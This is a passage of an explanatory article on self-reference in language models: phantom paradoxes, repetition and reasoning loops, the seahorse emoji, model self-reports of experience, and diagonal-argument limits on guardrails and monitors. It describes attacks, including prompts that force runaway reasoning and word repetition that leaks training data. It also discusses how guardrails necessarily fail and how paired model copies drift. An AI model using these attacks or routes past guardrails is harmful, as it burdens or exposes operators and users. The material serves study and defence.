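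The word "true" doesn't cause the gap either. Half of the circular prompts were worded in terms of bits instead of truth, and the gap was 32.1 points with that wording and 29.9 points with the truth wording.

Difficulty does not explain the result either. The models solved only 18% of the constraint twins, a smaller share than for the circular systems, yet reported a contradiction in 9% of them. Their most common mistake was to answer "underdetermined". Since a constraint twin has the same solutions as its circular system, the difference must come from how the problem is presented.

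The circular form seems to make the models readier to answer "inconsistent", whether or not that is right. They gave this answer for 64% of circular systems without a solution, but also for 43% of those with at least one. They do not necessarily reason better about constraints. When Bae rewrote the 36 systems without a solution as constraints, correct reports of a contradiction fell to 16%. On a separate set of ordinary constraint problems, the four models recognised the contradiction in three of their 32 attempts at contradictory ones.

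### Self-reference or unresolved dependence

These comparisons rule out the logic of the system as the trigger, but they don't separate self-reference from ungroundedness, because the grounded twins have no cycles and every circular system in the main collection is ungrounded. Bae therefore wrote a smaller set of sentences in ordinary English that all refer to themselves, though only some are grounded. The models reported contradictions 23.4 points more often for the ungrounded sentences than for grounded ones with the same truth value. Qwen answered every grounded sentence correctly.

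This suggests that unresolved dependence is the cause, though the set has only 16 families of wordings, some of them closely related in structure. The gap was also larger for sentences whose only consistent value is false (37.5 points) than for those whose only consistent value is true (9.4 points). "This sentence is both true and false", for example, is false, but a model could easily mistake it for a sentence with no consistent value because it asserts a contradiction. This confusion may partly explain the larger gap.

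Fifteen of the 56 core systems, unlike the system of A, B and C, can be solved by repeated recalculation from any starting guess. Gemma reported a contradiction in 57% of these, compared with 63% of the other circular systems and 4% of the grounded twins. The larger Llama and Qwen showed the same pattern. If the models worked by guessing and correcting, they should have done much better on these fifteen than on the other circular systems. Their performance seems to depend instead on whether evaluation can start from known values.

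A cleaner test would use statements that are both circular and grounded. Suppose A's statement is "Either B's statement is true or snow is white", and B's is "A's statement is true". Each refers to the other, but A's statement is true because snow is white, and that makes B's statement true. If models rarely called such systems contradictory, circularity alone would be harmless. If they often did, groundedness would matter less than the present evidence suggests.

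### Readings from inside the models

Bae also looked for the right answer in the models' internal activity before they generated any text. For each layer, Bae subtracted the average activity on 64 false sums from the average on 64 true ones, which gives a direction pointing from "false" to "true". Bae used only layers where this direction reliably separated true from false sums that had not been used to compute it, then measured how far along the direction the activity at the end of each question lay.

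The score, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true case lies further towards "true" than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. For grounded twins, AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.85 depending on the model. It was between 0.44 and 0.51 for circular systems, so this direction carried no information about their answers.

Two other results count against the idea that models report a contradiction because they haven't worked out the value. First, the stronger signal for grounded twins came almost entirely from the 27 families in which the statement's value could be settled in one step. In the 29 that needed more steps, the signal was hardly stronger than for circular systems, yet the gap in false contradictions was 31.0 points in both groups. Second, the models' activity showed little sign of the answer for constraint twins, which they seldom called contradictory. That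 contradicted one of Bae's predictions. However, models may work out harder values while writing their answer, which these measurements would miss.

Two more predictions failed. Circular systems were expected to cause larger changes in late-layer activity, but the difference was close to zero. They were also expected to spread the model's attention, the mechanism that draws information from earlier tokens, more widely, but it was slightly narrower.

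The earlier version of the paper had reported the opposite result on attention as a main finding. That version measured 106 properties of the same four models on 300 prompts. Paradoxes and similar prompts differed clearly from harmless self-reference in 281 of 397 comparisons, but from hard questions with a consistent answer in only 56. The prompts in its groups also differed in subject and wording. The two versions measure attention differently, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the effect disappeared in comparisons with carefully matched twins.

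A classifier using 15 internal measurements could tell a circular system from its grounded twin almost perfectly within one model. When trained on three models and tested on the fourth, it still worked for the larger Llama and for Qwen. On Gemma its AUC was 0.05, so it nearly always picked the wrong twin. It evidently learned features of particular models rather than a general sign of unresolved truth.

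### How far the results extend

*Phantom Paradoxes* has a single author, and nobody seems to have replicated it. The four models it tested are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Every prompt used the same format and asked for a brief explanation, which may discourage models from working through the cases as a circular system requires.

Individual answers were also unstable. The computer processed prompts in batches, and the rounding of its calculations depends slightly on the batch, which can change how a long answer develops. When Bae reran 16 of the prompts on each model, one at a time, only 41 of the 64 verdicts stayed the same. In a second check, 175 of 256 did. But the changes didn't favour either side. On the prompts in the second check, the gap between circular systems and grounded twins was 27.3 points in the original run and 30.5 in the repeat, so the average effect is much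 better established than any single verdict.

Tests of newer models include circular statements, mostly as knights-and-knaves puzzles. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which. The system of A, B and C becomes such a puzzle if A calls B a knight, B calls C a knave, and C calls A a knave and B a knight. *GardenBench* (2026), a daily test of language models, includes ten of these puzzles with three to six speakers. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) uses a version with two speakers.

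In the two-speaker version, every puzzle has exactly one solution and the model must give a type for each speaker. The model can't report a contradiction without failing to answer, so a high score reveals little about phantom paradoxes. Training on such puzzles could even encourage the opposite mistake of inventing a solution for a system that has none. A test of only real paradoxes would also be flawed, because a model could get full marks by always answering "paradox". Bae recommends mixing systems with and without solutions and adding grounded twins. No one appears to have published such a test of the leading models.

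The nearest evidence concerns riddles, which don't involve circular truth. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave models riddles that depend on a trick and similar ones with no trick. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98.8% of the trick riddles but only 30.1% of the others, often because it looked for a trick that wasn't there. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 97.8% to 91.1%. A strong model can therefore respond to a familiar form instead of the actual question, though Gemini's results suggest that this isn't inevitable. Anthropic and Google have both released stronger models since.

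### Using an external solver

*Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) explains how to prepare a knights-and-knaves puzzle for a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. Each speaker becomes a variable that is true for a knight and false for a knave, and each statement becomes a condition that the statement is true exactly when its speaker is a knight. In the example, these conditions are the three equations given earlier.

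The solver can then choose among Bae's four answers with two searches, first for a solution in which the statement is true and then for one in which it is false. If only one search succeeds, the answer is "true" or "false" accordingly. If both succeed, as with the truth-teller, the statement is underdetermined. If both fail, as with the liar, the system is inconsistent. For C in the example, the first search fails and the second finds the solution. The solver doesn't need a grounded starting point, because it checks whole sets of values.

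The solver has to do the search. Accuracy fell from 32% to 18% on the constraint twins, where the conditions are written out but the model still has to solve them. Bae suggests passing circular rules to a solver instead of filtering them out, but didn't test this. A filter that blocked every circular reference would also discard systems that have solutions.

A solver removes the phantom paradoxes if the model translates the statements into equations correctly. A translation mistake could turn a solvable system into a contradictory one. Translation is easy for puzzles with a fixed form and harder for ordinary prose, where it may be unclear what "this" refers to. Nobody has yet measured how often models translate circular statements correctly.

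## When a model's own output becomes its input

A language model can get caught in a loop even without being given a circular puzzle, because everything it writes becomes part of its input and normally stays there. If the third sentence of an answer contains a mistake, the model has to continue from it, and the most likely continuation may build on the mistake. A pattern such as a repeated phrase can reinforce itself in the same way.

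### How one repetition leads to the next

Suppose a model has written a sentence and has a 10% chance of writing it again, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that each repetition multiplies the odds of another by four. The chance of another copy is then 31% after one repetition, 64% after two, 88% after three and 97% after four. The probability of four repetitions in a row is 0.10 × 0.31 × 0.64 × 0.88, or about 1.7%, compared with 0.01% if the chance had stayed at 10%.

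In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this growth in a network with 750 million weights. They gave it the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and recorded the probability of every token. On the second copy, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than on the first. The probabilities rose with further copies, then levelled off. The same happened with strings of random tokens, though the probabilities rose faster and further for ordinary sentences.

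The network can't have learned to repeat sentences by imitation alone, since only about 0.02% of the sentences in human text of this kind repeat the one before. Xu and colleagues suggest that it learned the shortcut of finding an earlier place where the same words occurred and copying what came next. Copying this way works well for names and set phrases.

A few looping examples in the training data can also be enough to make a model get stuck repeating itself. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on random walks through a graph. When one training example in a thousand was an endless loop, the network's probability of repeating a loop climbed towards 1 as the loop continued. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant.

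Users can make loops rarer by raising the temperature, a number that divides all the scores before the softmax. Odds of 4 to 1 between two tokens at a temperature of 1 become 16 to 1 at 0.5, and at zero the program always picks the most probable token. A higher temperature makes the model more likely to leave a loop, but also more likely to pick a bad token.

Another remedy, the repetition penalty, lowers the score of tokens that have already occurred. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports that a penalty of at least 1.15 often helped, but that at 1.30 a model's standard refusal became "I cannot help with thus". *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with training a model to suppress the internal features that drive endless repetition. Those features are also active in normal repetition, so suppressing them could damage the model's ability to repeat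 things when it should.

Small open models still sometimes fail by falling into repetition loops. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (2026), models corrected the output of text-recognition software. On one set of inputs, 3.37% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers and 1.42% of Qwen3-VL-8B's contained a loop. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 5 produced none.

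### Reasoning in circles

Better training data and larger models had made loops less common in chatbots, but reasoning models brought them back. Pipis and colleagues tested open models on AIME, an American school mathematics contest, and counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 words or word pieces appeared at least 20 times. At temperature zero, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped 30% of the time, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose answers it was trained on, looped 4% of the time. The small model looped on 51% of attempts at the hardest problems and 13% of attempts at the easiest.

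Their explanation is that a model that learns imperfectly can become more likely to go back than to take any one step forward. Suppose that, at some point in a task, the training examples take the right next step 70% of the time and return to the start 30% of the time. A model that can't tell the right step from four wrong ones will divide the 70% equally among the five, giving each 14%. Returning to the start is then the most probable action, so at temperature zero the model returns every time.

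The graph experiment reproduced this. Raising the temperature to 1 added enough randomness to break most of the loops, but it didn't teach the network the right step. The network still needed 67.4 tokens on average, 2.74 times the 24.6 a perfect learner would have needed.

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks that trigger loops. Their LoopBench collection has 700 problems of seven kinds, including long division, square roots, the Tower of Hanoi and logical paradoxes. They counted loops of digits separately from loops of statements. The table gives the percentage of responses that looped.

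| Model | AIME 2025, all loops | LoopBench, digits | LoopBench, statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.67 | 17.14 | 44.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 6.67 | 14.00 | 36.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.33 | 18.86 | 10.43 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.00 | 26.43 | 4.29 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.00 | 24.76 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 0.00 | 5.00 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 0.00 | 4.43 | 0.29 |

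Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct isn't a reasoning model, and it hardly ever repeated statements. Duan and colleagues conclude that a model's size makes no significant difference, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. But in Duan and colleagues' own figures, size seems to affect the two kinds of loop differently. Loops of statements became rarer with size in both families in the table, while loops of digits became more common in Qwen3. The contest problems probably produce mostly loops of statements.

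Before a model gets stuck in a loop of repeated statements, it makes the same point in different words and starts many sentences with "But" or "Wait". Once it begins repeating itself word for word, its uncertainty about the next token falls almost to zero. The network's internal activity changes before then, and Duan and colleagues use this change to predict the loop.

Attackers can deliberately cause excessive reasoning. *LoopGuard* (2026) cites work in which crafted prompts reliably drove models into sustained repetition. The hidden-puzzle attack that Rajeev and colleagues cite increased the number of tokens 46-fold, and it can increase computation by more than that because attention relates each new token to all the earlier ones. If an answer grew from 1,000 tokens to 46,000, the number of token pairs would rise about 2,100-fold.

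A model that generates more reasoning than it needs but still answers correctly wastes money without making an error. The model fails if it reaches the length limit before answering, as Qwen3-VL often did on Bae's circular statements.

### When a model has to repeat itself

Models have the opposite problem when asked to repeat a word indefinitely. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues reported that ChatGPT, after many repetitions, stopped repeating the word and produced unrelated text, some of it reproduced from its training data. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced this failure to how models handle the first token of a text.

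Later tokens direct a great deal of their attention to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. It seems to absorb attention that isn't needed elsewhere. In Llama 2, the first layer's attention heads, the units that draw information from other positions, attend more to tokens that differ from the current one. The first token can attend only to itself because nothing comes before it, and this distinguishes it from the others. One or two neurons in the next layer respond to this difference by adding very large values, which attract attention in all the later layers.

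This method fails on a long row of identical tokens. If attention were spread equally over ten opening tokens and 990 copies of one word, the opening tokens would receive only 1% of it. The copies would receive the other 99%, so the result would be almost what the network computes for that word alone at the start. Yona and colleagues prove that the two results become indistinguishable as the number of copies grows. The network then treats the copies as first tokens, and its normal processing breaks down. In the four models they tested, this took from several hundred to several thousand repetitions.

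Switching off the responsible neurons removed the large values, which is good evidence for that part of the account. Holding one of these neurons at its ordinary level also stopped the departures in the researchers' examples and changed scores on standard tests by less than two points. But some words never triggered the effect in Llama 2, and nobody has explained why the text that follows should come from the training data. The researchers' example from the open model Pythia-12b paraphrases a web page rather than copying it.

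A model that loses track of its task has failed, and if it reproduces training text, it can also expose private information. People who repeat a word many times report that it briefly loses its meaning, but they don't start reciting something else.

### The seahorse emoji

In 2025, users discovered that asking ChatGPT for a seahorse emoji, which does not exist, could make it produce a long series of wrong emojis and corrections. Tangermann's *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire* reports that it offered a unicorn, a dragon and various fish, and that one user received hundreds of emojis. Claude Sonnet 4 made similar mistakes, while Google's AI Mode correctly answered that there was no seahorse emoji.

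The programmer Theia Vogel, quoted in duncan.dev's *LLMs and the seahorse emoji*, suggests two sources for language models' false belief that a seahorse emoji exists. Many people share the belief, so it probably appears in the training text. It is also a reasonable guess, since many other sea animals have an emoji.

The loop comes from the step that turns the network's internal state into a token. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* relays Brian Huang's explanation. To write an emoji, the network forms an internal state that combines the subject with "emoji", and the output layer picks the token whose vector matches it best. This produces the right emoji for a fish, but no token matches a seahorse emoji, so the output layer picks a near neighbour, such as a unicorn. The network can detect that the unicorn is the wrong animal only after it has become part of the input. It then writes a correction,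 forms the same internal state again and gets another neighbour.

Tangermann blames the chatbot's eagerness to please, which might explain why it begins with "yes" but not why it produces a unicorn right after writing that a seahorse will follow.

The wrong emojis are harmless errors, but they show that noticing a mistake isn't enough to correct it. The model correctly rejected each one but kept assuming that the right emoji existed. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), an essay on the rhetoric of self-correction, cites work by Huang and colleagues in which models often failed to correct their reasoning without outside information and sometimes made it worse. Here, searching the official emoji list would have ended the loop.

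### Two copies in conversation

A second copy of the same model isn't much of an outside check on the first. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 describes open-ended conversations between two copies, with no task or human participant. According to *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025), the word "consciousness" came up in every conversation. Virtually all ended in what Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss attractor state", in which the copies described themselves as consciousness recognising itself, exchanged symbols or mantras, and finally fell silent. Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to do this.

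Self-reinforcement is a plausible explanation for the drift. A person would change the subject or get bored, but a second copy of the model has the same slight preferences as the first. If each reply is a little warmer or more philosophical than the last message, the changes can add up to a large shift over thirty replies. If this explanation is right, the theme should depend on the model, and pairing two different models or having a person interrupt regularly should weaken the drift. Self-reinforcement doesn't explain why the theme was consciousness rather than some other subject.

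The copies had no task, so they didn't get anything wrong, and the drift is best described as unusual behaviour. It would become a failure if two agents drifted in the same way while they were supposed to be checking each other's work.

### Reports of experience

Berg and colleagues tried to produce a similar state in a single model. They described a "self-referential feedback loop" in the prompt and told the model to focus on focus itself, stay with the present state and keep feeding its output back into its input. After the model replied, they asked a fixed question about what, "if anything", the direct subjective experience was. A second language model then judged whether the answer reported an experience.

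They ran this 50 times on each of seven models and compared it with three controls. In one, they asked the model for a history of the Roman Empire that built on its own previous output. In another, they asked it for ideas about consciousness, and in the third they asked only the final question. With the self-referential prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash reported an experience in 66% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 96%, and the GPT and Claude models in 100%. Six of the seven models did so in at most 2% of trials under any control. Claude 4 Opus did so in 82% of trials after the Roman history, 22% after the ideas about consciousness, and 100% when asked only the final question.

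Three more experiments followed:

- In Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers weakened or strengthened internal features related to deception and role-play, then asked whether the model was conscious. It answered yes in 96% of trials with the features weakened and 16% with them strengthened.
- They asked each model for five adjectives describing its current state. The answers resembled one another more after the self-referential prompt, with an average cosine similarity of 0.657 against 0.587 to 0.628 for the controls.
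- They gave the models 50 paradoxical tasks, such as proving that 1 + 1 = 3 while confirming that this is false, and asked whether the puzzle caused any inner conflict. A language model scored the answers for introspection from 1 to 5, and the scores were highest after the self-referential prompt.

Berg and colleagues argue that sustained self-reference, which several theories of consciousness treat as important, reliably produces reports of subjective experience, though they don't claim that the models are conscious. They also argue that ordinary role-play can't explain the reports. If the models were playing a part, strengthening the role-play features should have increased the reports, but it reduced them. They suggest that the models may instead be performing when they deny having experiences. Asking for ideas about consciousness had almost no effect, so they conclude that the topic alone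 isn't responsible.

The prompt itself may still be causing the effect. It forbids "abstract, third-person explanations", which makes the usual disclaimer about being an AI harder to give, and none of the controls has such a rule. The researchers tried five wordings to show that the effect was robust, but all five include some version of the rule. A better control would keep the rule but have the model focus on something else, such as a candle.

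The prompt may also explain the adjectives. Gemini 2.5 Flash described its state as focused, present, recursive, self-referential and disciplined, and four of those five words come almost directly from the prompt. The very small p-values for this experiment are also misleading, because the 9,591 comparisons are all the possible pairs among only 139 answers. The instruction was still in the model's input when it answered the paradoxes, so it may have raised those scores by continuing to shape the model's style.

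Every condition feeds the model's output back into its input, including the one about Roman history, so this feedback can't be the cause. The conditions differ in their text. Instructions to attend to attention resemble guided meditation, and the training data must contain many first-person accounts of what people feel when they follow such instructions. Berg and colleagues accept that a model could draw on these accounts without representing them internally as role-play, which would also be consistent with the result from Llama.

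There is also reason to doubt the scoring. The judge counted 100% of Claude 4 Opus's answers with no preparation as reports of experience, but the published samples of those answers are all uncertain. In one, the model says it "cannot identify a clear subjective experience". Either the samples are unrepresentative or the judge scored too leniently.

Better evidence would link the reports to something measurable inside the model. A forum post, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, discusses experiments in which researchers insert a concept into a model's internal activity and ask whether it notices. In one replication, large open models could detect that something was unusual but couldn't identify what. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews such work and concludes that current models have at most "quasi-introspection",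 with incomplete access to their own workings.

Nobody knows whether these models have experiences, so neither reporting an experience nor denying one is a demonstrated failure. The experiments show that one paragraph of instructions can move most of these models from almost never reporting an experience to nearly always reporting one. The answers are poor evidence for or against experience until someone can tell whether the instructions changed the model's state or only its choice of words.

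## What diagonal arguments prove about unavoidable failures

Suppose a machine must answer every question with "yes" or "no", and we ask it, "Will your answer to this question be no?" "Yes" is wrong because the machine didn't answer "no", and "no" is wrong because it did. More information or faster computation would not let it answer correctly.

A bystander can answer correctly, because the correct answer is the opposite of the machine's and the bystander's answer doesn't affect what the machine says. A person can face the same problem as the machine. A forum thread, *Self Referential Undecidability Construed as Incorrect Questions*, quotes a 2004 version by Daryl McCullough, in which Jack has to give a truthful yes-or-no answer to "Will Jack's answer to this question be no?" Anyone except Jack can answer it correctly.

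A machine that is allowed to abstain can avoid the error by replying "I can't answer that", which isn't false. The correct answer is then "no", which the machine still can't give, but it has only missed a truth. Other replies are less convincing. In a letter on the *An Impossible Machine* page of the mathematics site Cut the Knot, a reader suggests "My answer is 'no'", which is false if the questioner counts it as a "yes".

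More computing power wouldn't help. Wolpert (2007) proves in *Physical limits of inference* that any physical device that makes predictions has limits of this kind, whatever the laws of physics are. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), he applies this to Laplace's demon, an imaginary intellect that knows the exact state of the universe. Suppose we ask the demon whether, at noon, it will not be thinking "yes" in reply. The demon cannot answer correctly even if the universe has only finitely many possible states, and even if it can compute things that no ordinary computer can.

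### Records, programs and proofs

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter tells a story with the same logic. A crab buys a record player that can supposedly reproduce any sound. A tortoise studies its design, works out which vibrations would shake it to pieces, and makes a record that produces them, called "I Cannot Be Played on Record Player 1". A crude player survives this record because it can't reproduce the sounds, and a good player of another design may play it safely. But for every sufficiently good player, there is a record that will destroy it.

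The tortoise's method is a diagonal argument, a proof that builds, from a system's own description, a case that the system must get wrong. Alan Turing used one in 1936 for what is now called the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Suppose that a checker, H, always answers this correctly. We can then write a program D that works as follows:

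1. D receives the text of a program p.
2. It uses H to check whether p stops when p receives its own text as input.
3. If H answers "stops", D enters an endless loop. If H answers "runs forever", D stops.

We give D its own text as input. If H answers that D will stop, D loops, and if H answers that D will run forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist. *Self-referential basis of undecidable dynamics* (Prokopenko, Harré and colleagues, 2017) identifies three requirements for results of this kind: programs can serve as data for other programs, the computation can use unlimited memory, and the system can reverse an answer.

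A solver that is allowed to give no answer can avoid giving a wrong one. *Adversarial Problems and the Limits of Uniform Resolution* (2025) considers programs that a general solver can't answer questions about, such as one that runs the solver on the program's own text and stops only if the solver answers that it will run forever. A solver that makes no errors never gives that answer, since doing so would make the program stop. The program therefore runs forever, and the solver can't report this.

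Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 applies to any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and that a computer can list. For any such set, there is a sentence G that is equivalent to "these axioms don't prove G". If the axioms proved G, they would also prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G. Consistent axioms therefore don't prove G, which makes G true. This last step works because the equivalence follows from basic arithmetic alone. *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences* (2023) shows that even consistent axioms can prove a false equivalence between a sentence and its own unprovability, and that sentence can be both unprovable and false.

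Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to nearly every question about what programs do, such as whether a program ever deletes a file. Given any program p, we can write a new one that simulates p and then deletes a file. The new program deletes the file only if p stops, so a method that could always tell whether a program deletes a file would solve the halting problem. The theorem rules out methods that work for every program, but many individual cases are easy. The essay *Gödel’s Legacy* gives the example of a program that merely returns its input, which obviously stops.

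### When a perfect guardrail exists

A guardrail that blocks a language model's dangerous outputs may have to judge what a program would do. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove exactly when a perfect guardrail, or guard, is possible. They assume that:

- the policy is a fixed set of forbidden strings;
- the guard is a program that always finishes, and either blocks or passes each output;
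- the model can produce every finite string, given the right prompt and random choices.

A perfect guard blocks every forbidden output and no permitted one. Under these assumptions, such a guard is possible exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether a string is forbidden. If such an algorithm exists, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, if we have a perfect guard, we can use it to decide whether any given string is forbidden. We run the model on every combination of prompt and random choices in turn until it produces the string, and then check whether the guard blocks it. The third assumption guarantees that this search will end.

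If the policy is undecidable, every guard misclassifies infinitely many strings. If a guard made only finitely many errors, we could list them in a table, and the guard and the table together would decide the policy.

Whether a text contains a phrase from a banned list is decidable, so a perfect guard for that policy exists. No perfect guard exists for a policy that forbids all false statements of arithmetic and no true ones, or for one that forbids every program that would perform a harmful action. Amer and colleagues prove a similar result for messages that lead their recipient to do harm, but only for a recipient who carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory, so the result doesn't apply to persuading people.

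A cautious guard can still block every forbidden output, but under an undecidable policy it will also block infinitely many permitted ones. Amer and colleagues point out that the blocked outputs could include a warning or remedy that someone needs, so caution isn't automatically safe.

Perfect enforcement can be easier while a program runs than before it starts. A monitor that sees every action in advance and can stop it only has to step in when the program is about to delete a file, without predicting whether it ever will. This favours controlling an agent's actions over judging the text that requests them. Such a monitor doesn't help when a message's content is the harm, because it would have to judge the message before delivery.

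### A guardrail theorem with a gap

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, reaches a more sweeping conclusion, that some harmful prompts will evade any set of guardrails. The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem:

1. Prompts can have any length, and the policy forbids infinitely many of them, because adding a harmless opening to a forbidden prompt produces a longer forbidden prompt.
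2. A checker accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify.
3. For a number n and a forbidden prompt x, consider the statement "Every program that outputs x is longer than n." This is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts, because there are only finitely many programs of length n or less.
4. Suppose that the checker accepted a proof of this statement for some x. A program could then search through the forbidden prompts and the possible proofs until it found one that the checker accepted, and output that x. Writing n takes only about log₂ n bits, so for large n the program would be shorter than n, which contradicts the statement.

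The checker therefore can't verify some truths about program length. But Vassilev's conclusion is about whether a filter can recognise forbidden prompts. The search in step 4 even assumes that a program can go through the forbidden prompts one by one. A policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb" is a counterexample to the conclusion. It forbids infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies, but a simple text search enforces it perfectly.

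Vassilev also offers a version of the theorem for models with a limited prompt length. In one of the proof's two cases, the statement about program length is false, and Vassilev counts its lack of a proof as satisfying the theorem, even though a false statement shouldn't have a proof. Vassilev's practical advice to keep looking for new attacks and updating the rules is sensible with or without the theorem.

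### Every model in a list errs

Shi, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, apply a diagonal argument to a list of language models. They assume that each model is a program that assigns probabilities to possible answers, and that we can number the models and the questions. They then define every answer to question 1 as correct except model 1's most probable answer, every answer to question 2 as correct except model 2's, and so on. Model 7 therefore gives a wrong answer to question 7 with some probability, and no model in the list is free of error.

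This definition of truth ignores the facts. If question 7 is "What is the capital of France?" and model 7's most probable answer is "Paris", then "Paris" counts as wrong. The theorem shows that no model in the list is correct under every possible assignment of right answers, but it doesn't identify a real question that any model must get wrong. The most probable of 50,000 possible answers also has a probability of at least 1 in 50,000, so the proof guarantees only that the error rate on one question is at least 0.002%.

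Their second theorem proves that any model asked whether programs halt will be wrong about infinitely many of them. If it were wrong about only finitely many, the model and a finite table of corrections would together solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

Shi and colleagues argue that a model can escape these limits by consulting an outside source, as chatbots do when they search documents. Their proof treats the source as an oracle, an imaginary device whose answers are correct by definition, but a collection of documents isn't an oracle. Even with an oracle for the halting problem, a program couldn't solve some harder problems.

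### Gödel's sentence as an adversarial example

*Gödel's Sentence Is An Adversarial Example But Unsolvable* (Qi and Han, 2020) defines an adversarial example as an input on which two natural rules disagree, though both fit the training data. Such an input is adversarial because the data can't show which rule the developer wanted. The definition doesn't mention small changes.

One example uses a collection of millions of logical formulas. In one class, every formula is always true and also provable from four particular axioms. A network could learn either property as the rule for the class, and ordinary test examples wouldn't show which one it had learned. Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, separates the two rules because it is always true but can't be proved from the four axioms. If p is true, the whole formula is true. If p is false, then p → q is true, so (p → q) → p is false, and the whole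 formula is again true.

Gödel's sentence similarly shows that a true statement of arithmetic can be unprovable. Adding the sentence to the axioms makes it provable, but the enlarged set has a new Gödel sentence, and so does every later set made this way. Qi and Han compare these additions to adversarial training and conclude that no amount of such training can eliminate adversarial examples.

The point about competing rules is useful because photographs also fit two rules, one based on what people see and one based on non-robust features. The comparison with Gödel is weaker, because his theorem limits what axioms can prove, and a classifier doesn't need a proof to label a sentence "true". It can label any particular Gödel sentence correctly. The endless sequence also resembles the rounds of training against KataGo's attackers, but Go is a finite game, so Gödel's theorem gives no reason to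 expect that a new attacker will always succeed.

### Finite machines and rare errors

A network with limited input and output computes a finite function. There are about 10^7398 possible colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 brightness levels per colour channel. A table with the right label for each one would be a perfect classifier, so undecidability can't rule one out. Undecidability becomes an obstacle only when computation is unlimited, or when no algorithm can apply the policy to strings of every length. Amer and colleagues point out that a perfect guard exists for any policy once outputs have a maximum length. The phantom paradoxes described earlier were also avoidable, since a short search could solve those systems.

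Nobody could build the table of pictures. Amer and colleagues also prove that, for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can produce the right guard for every maximum length. *The Solver's Paradox for SAT* (2025) describes a similar gap between what is possible in principle and in practice. It constructs a bounded counterpart of Gödel's sentence from the description of a program that verifies solutions. A truth table, which lists every combination of true and false, can settle the sentence from outside. This table has at most about a million rows for a verifier of size 20, and at most about 10⁹⁰ for one of size 300.

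Infinitely many errors can still be rare. A guard that misclassified exactly one string of each length would make infinitely many errors, but an ordinary user would probably never encounter one. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of use, some guard blocks all forbidden outputs and almost never blocks a permitted one. This guard passes only the permitted strings in a finite set that covers nearly all use.

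Attackers don't choose typical inputs, so they can cause losses even if the guard's average error is tiny. Suppose that one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker, who succeeds half the time and causes at least $10,000 of damage with each success. The expected loss is then at least $5 per use. The same calculation applies to decidable policies, and the attack rate, success rate and damage have to be measured because they don't follow from the theorem.

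People also deal with undecidable problems by accepting less than a full solution. *Gödel's Legacy* points out that users "solve" the halting problem whenever they wait a while for a frozen program and then restart the computer. A developer can also replace the question "Will this program ever delete a file?" with "Will it delete one in its first million steps?" and run the program to find out.

### An impossibility claim that goes too far

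Yao (2025) claims in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* that any network complex enough to be useful must have catastrophic failures almost everywhere. Yao starts from the theorem that large enough networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like, and adds that almost all smooth functions are densely filled with singularities. Yao treats these singularities as points where a small change has a drastic effect, and concludes that useful networks must have them too.

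But a network's ability to approximate badly behaved functions doesn't mean that training produces one. Polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on an interval, but the polynomial x² has no sudden changes. The claim about smooth functions is also wrong. The theorem by Hassler Whitney that Yao cites shows that typical smooth maps from one plane to another have only folds along curves and cusps at isolated points.

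Yao's figures come from counting a catastrophe at every boundary where a ReLU neuron switches on. ReLU turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so at the boundary the slope changes but the output doesn't jump. Two such neurons can compute |x|, the distance of x from zero. Moving x by 0.01 changes |x| by at most 0.01, even at the boundary.

For a network with two inputs, Yao's formula gives a maximum safe size of about 0.00003 neurons or weights, so even a single neuron would far exceed it. Yao applies this limit to GPT-4, which has far more than two inputs, and concludes that GPT-4 is about 10¹⁷ times too large. Yet Yao concedes that a random input is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The geometric theorems discussed earlier make much narrower claims under explicit assumptions.

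### Lucas's argument and Whiteley's reply

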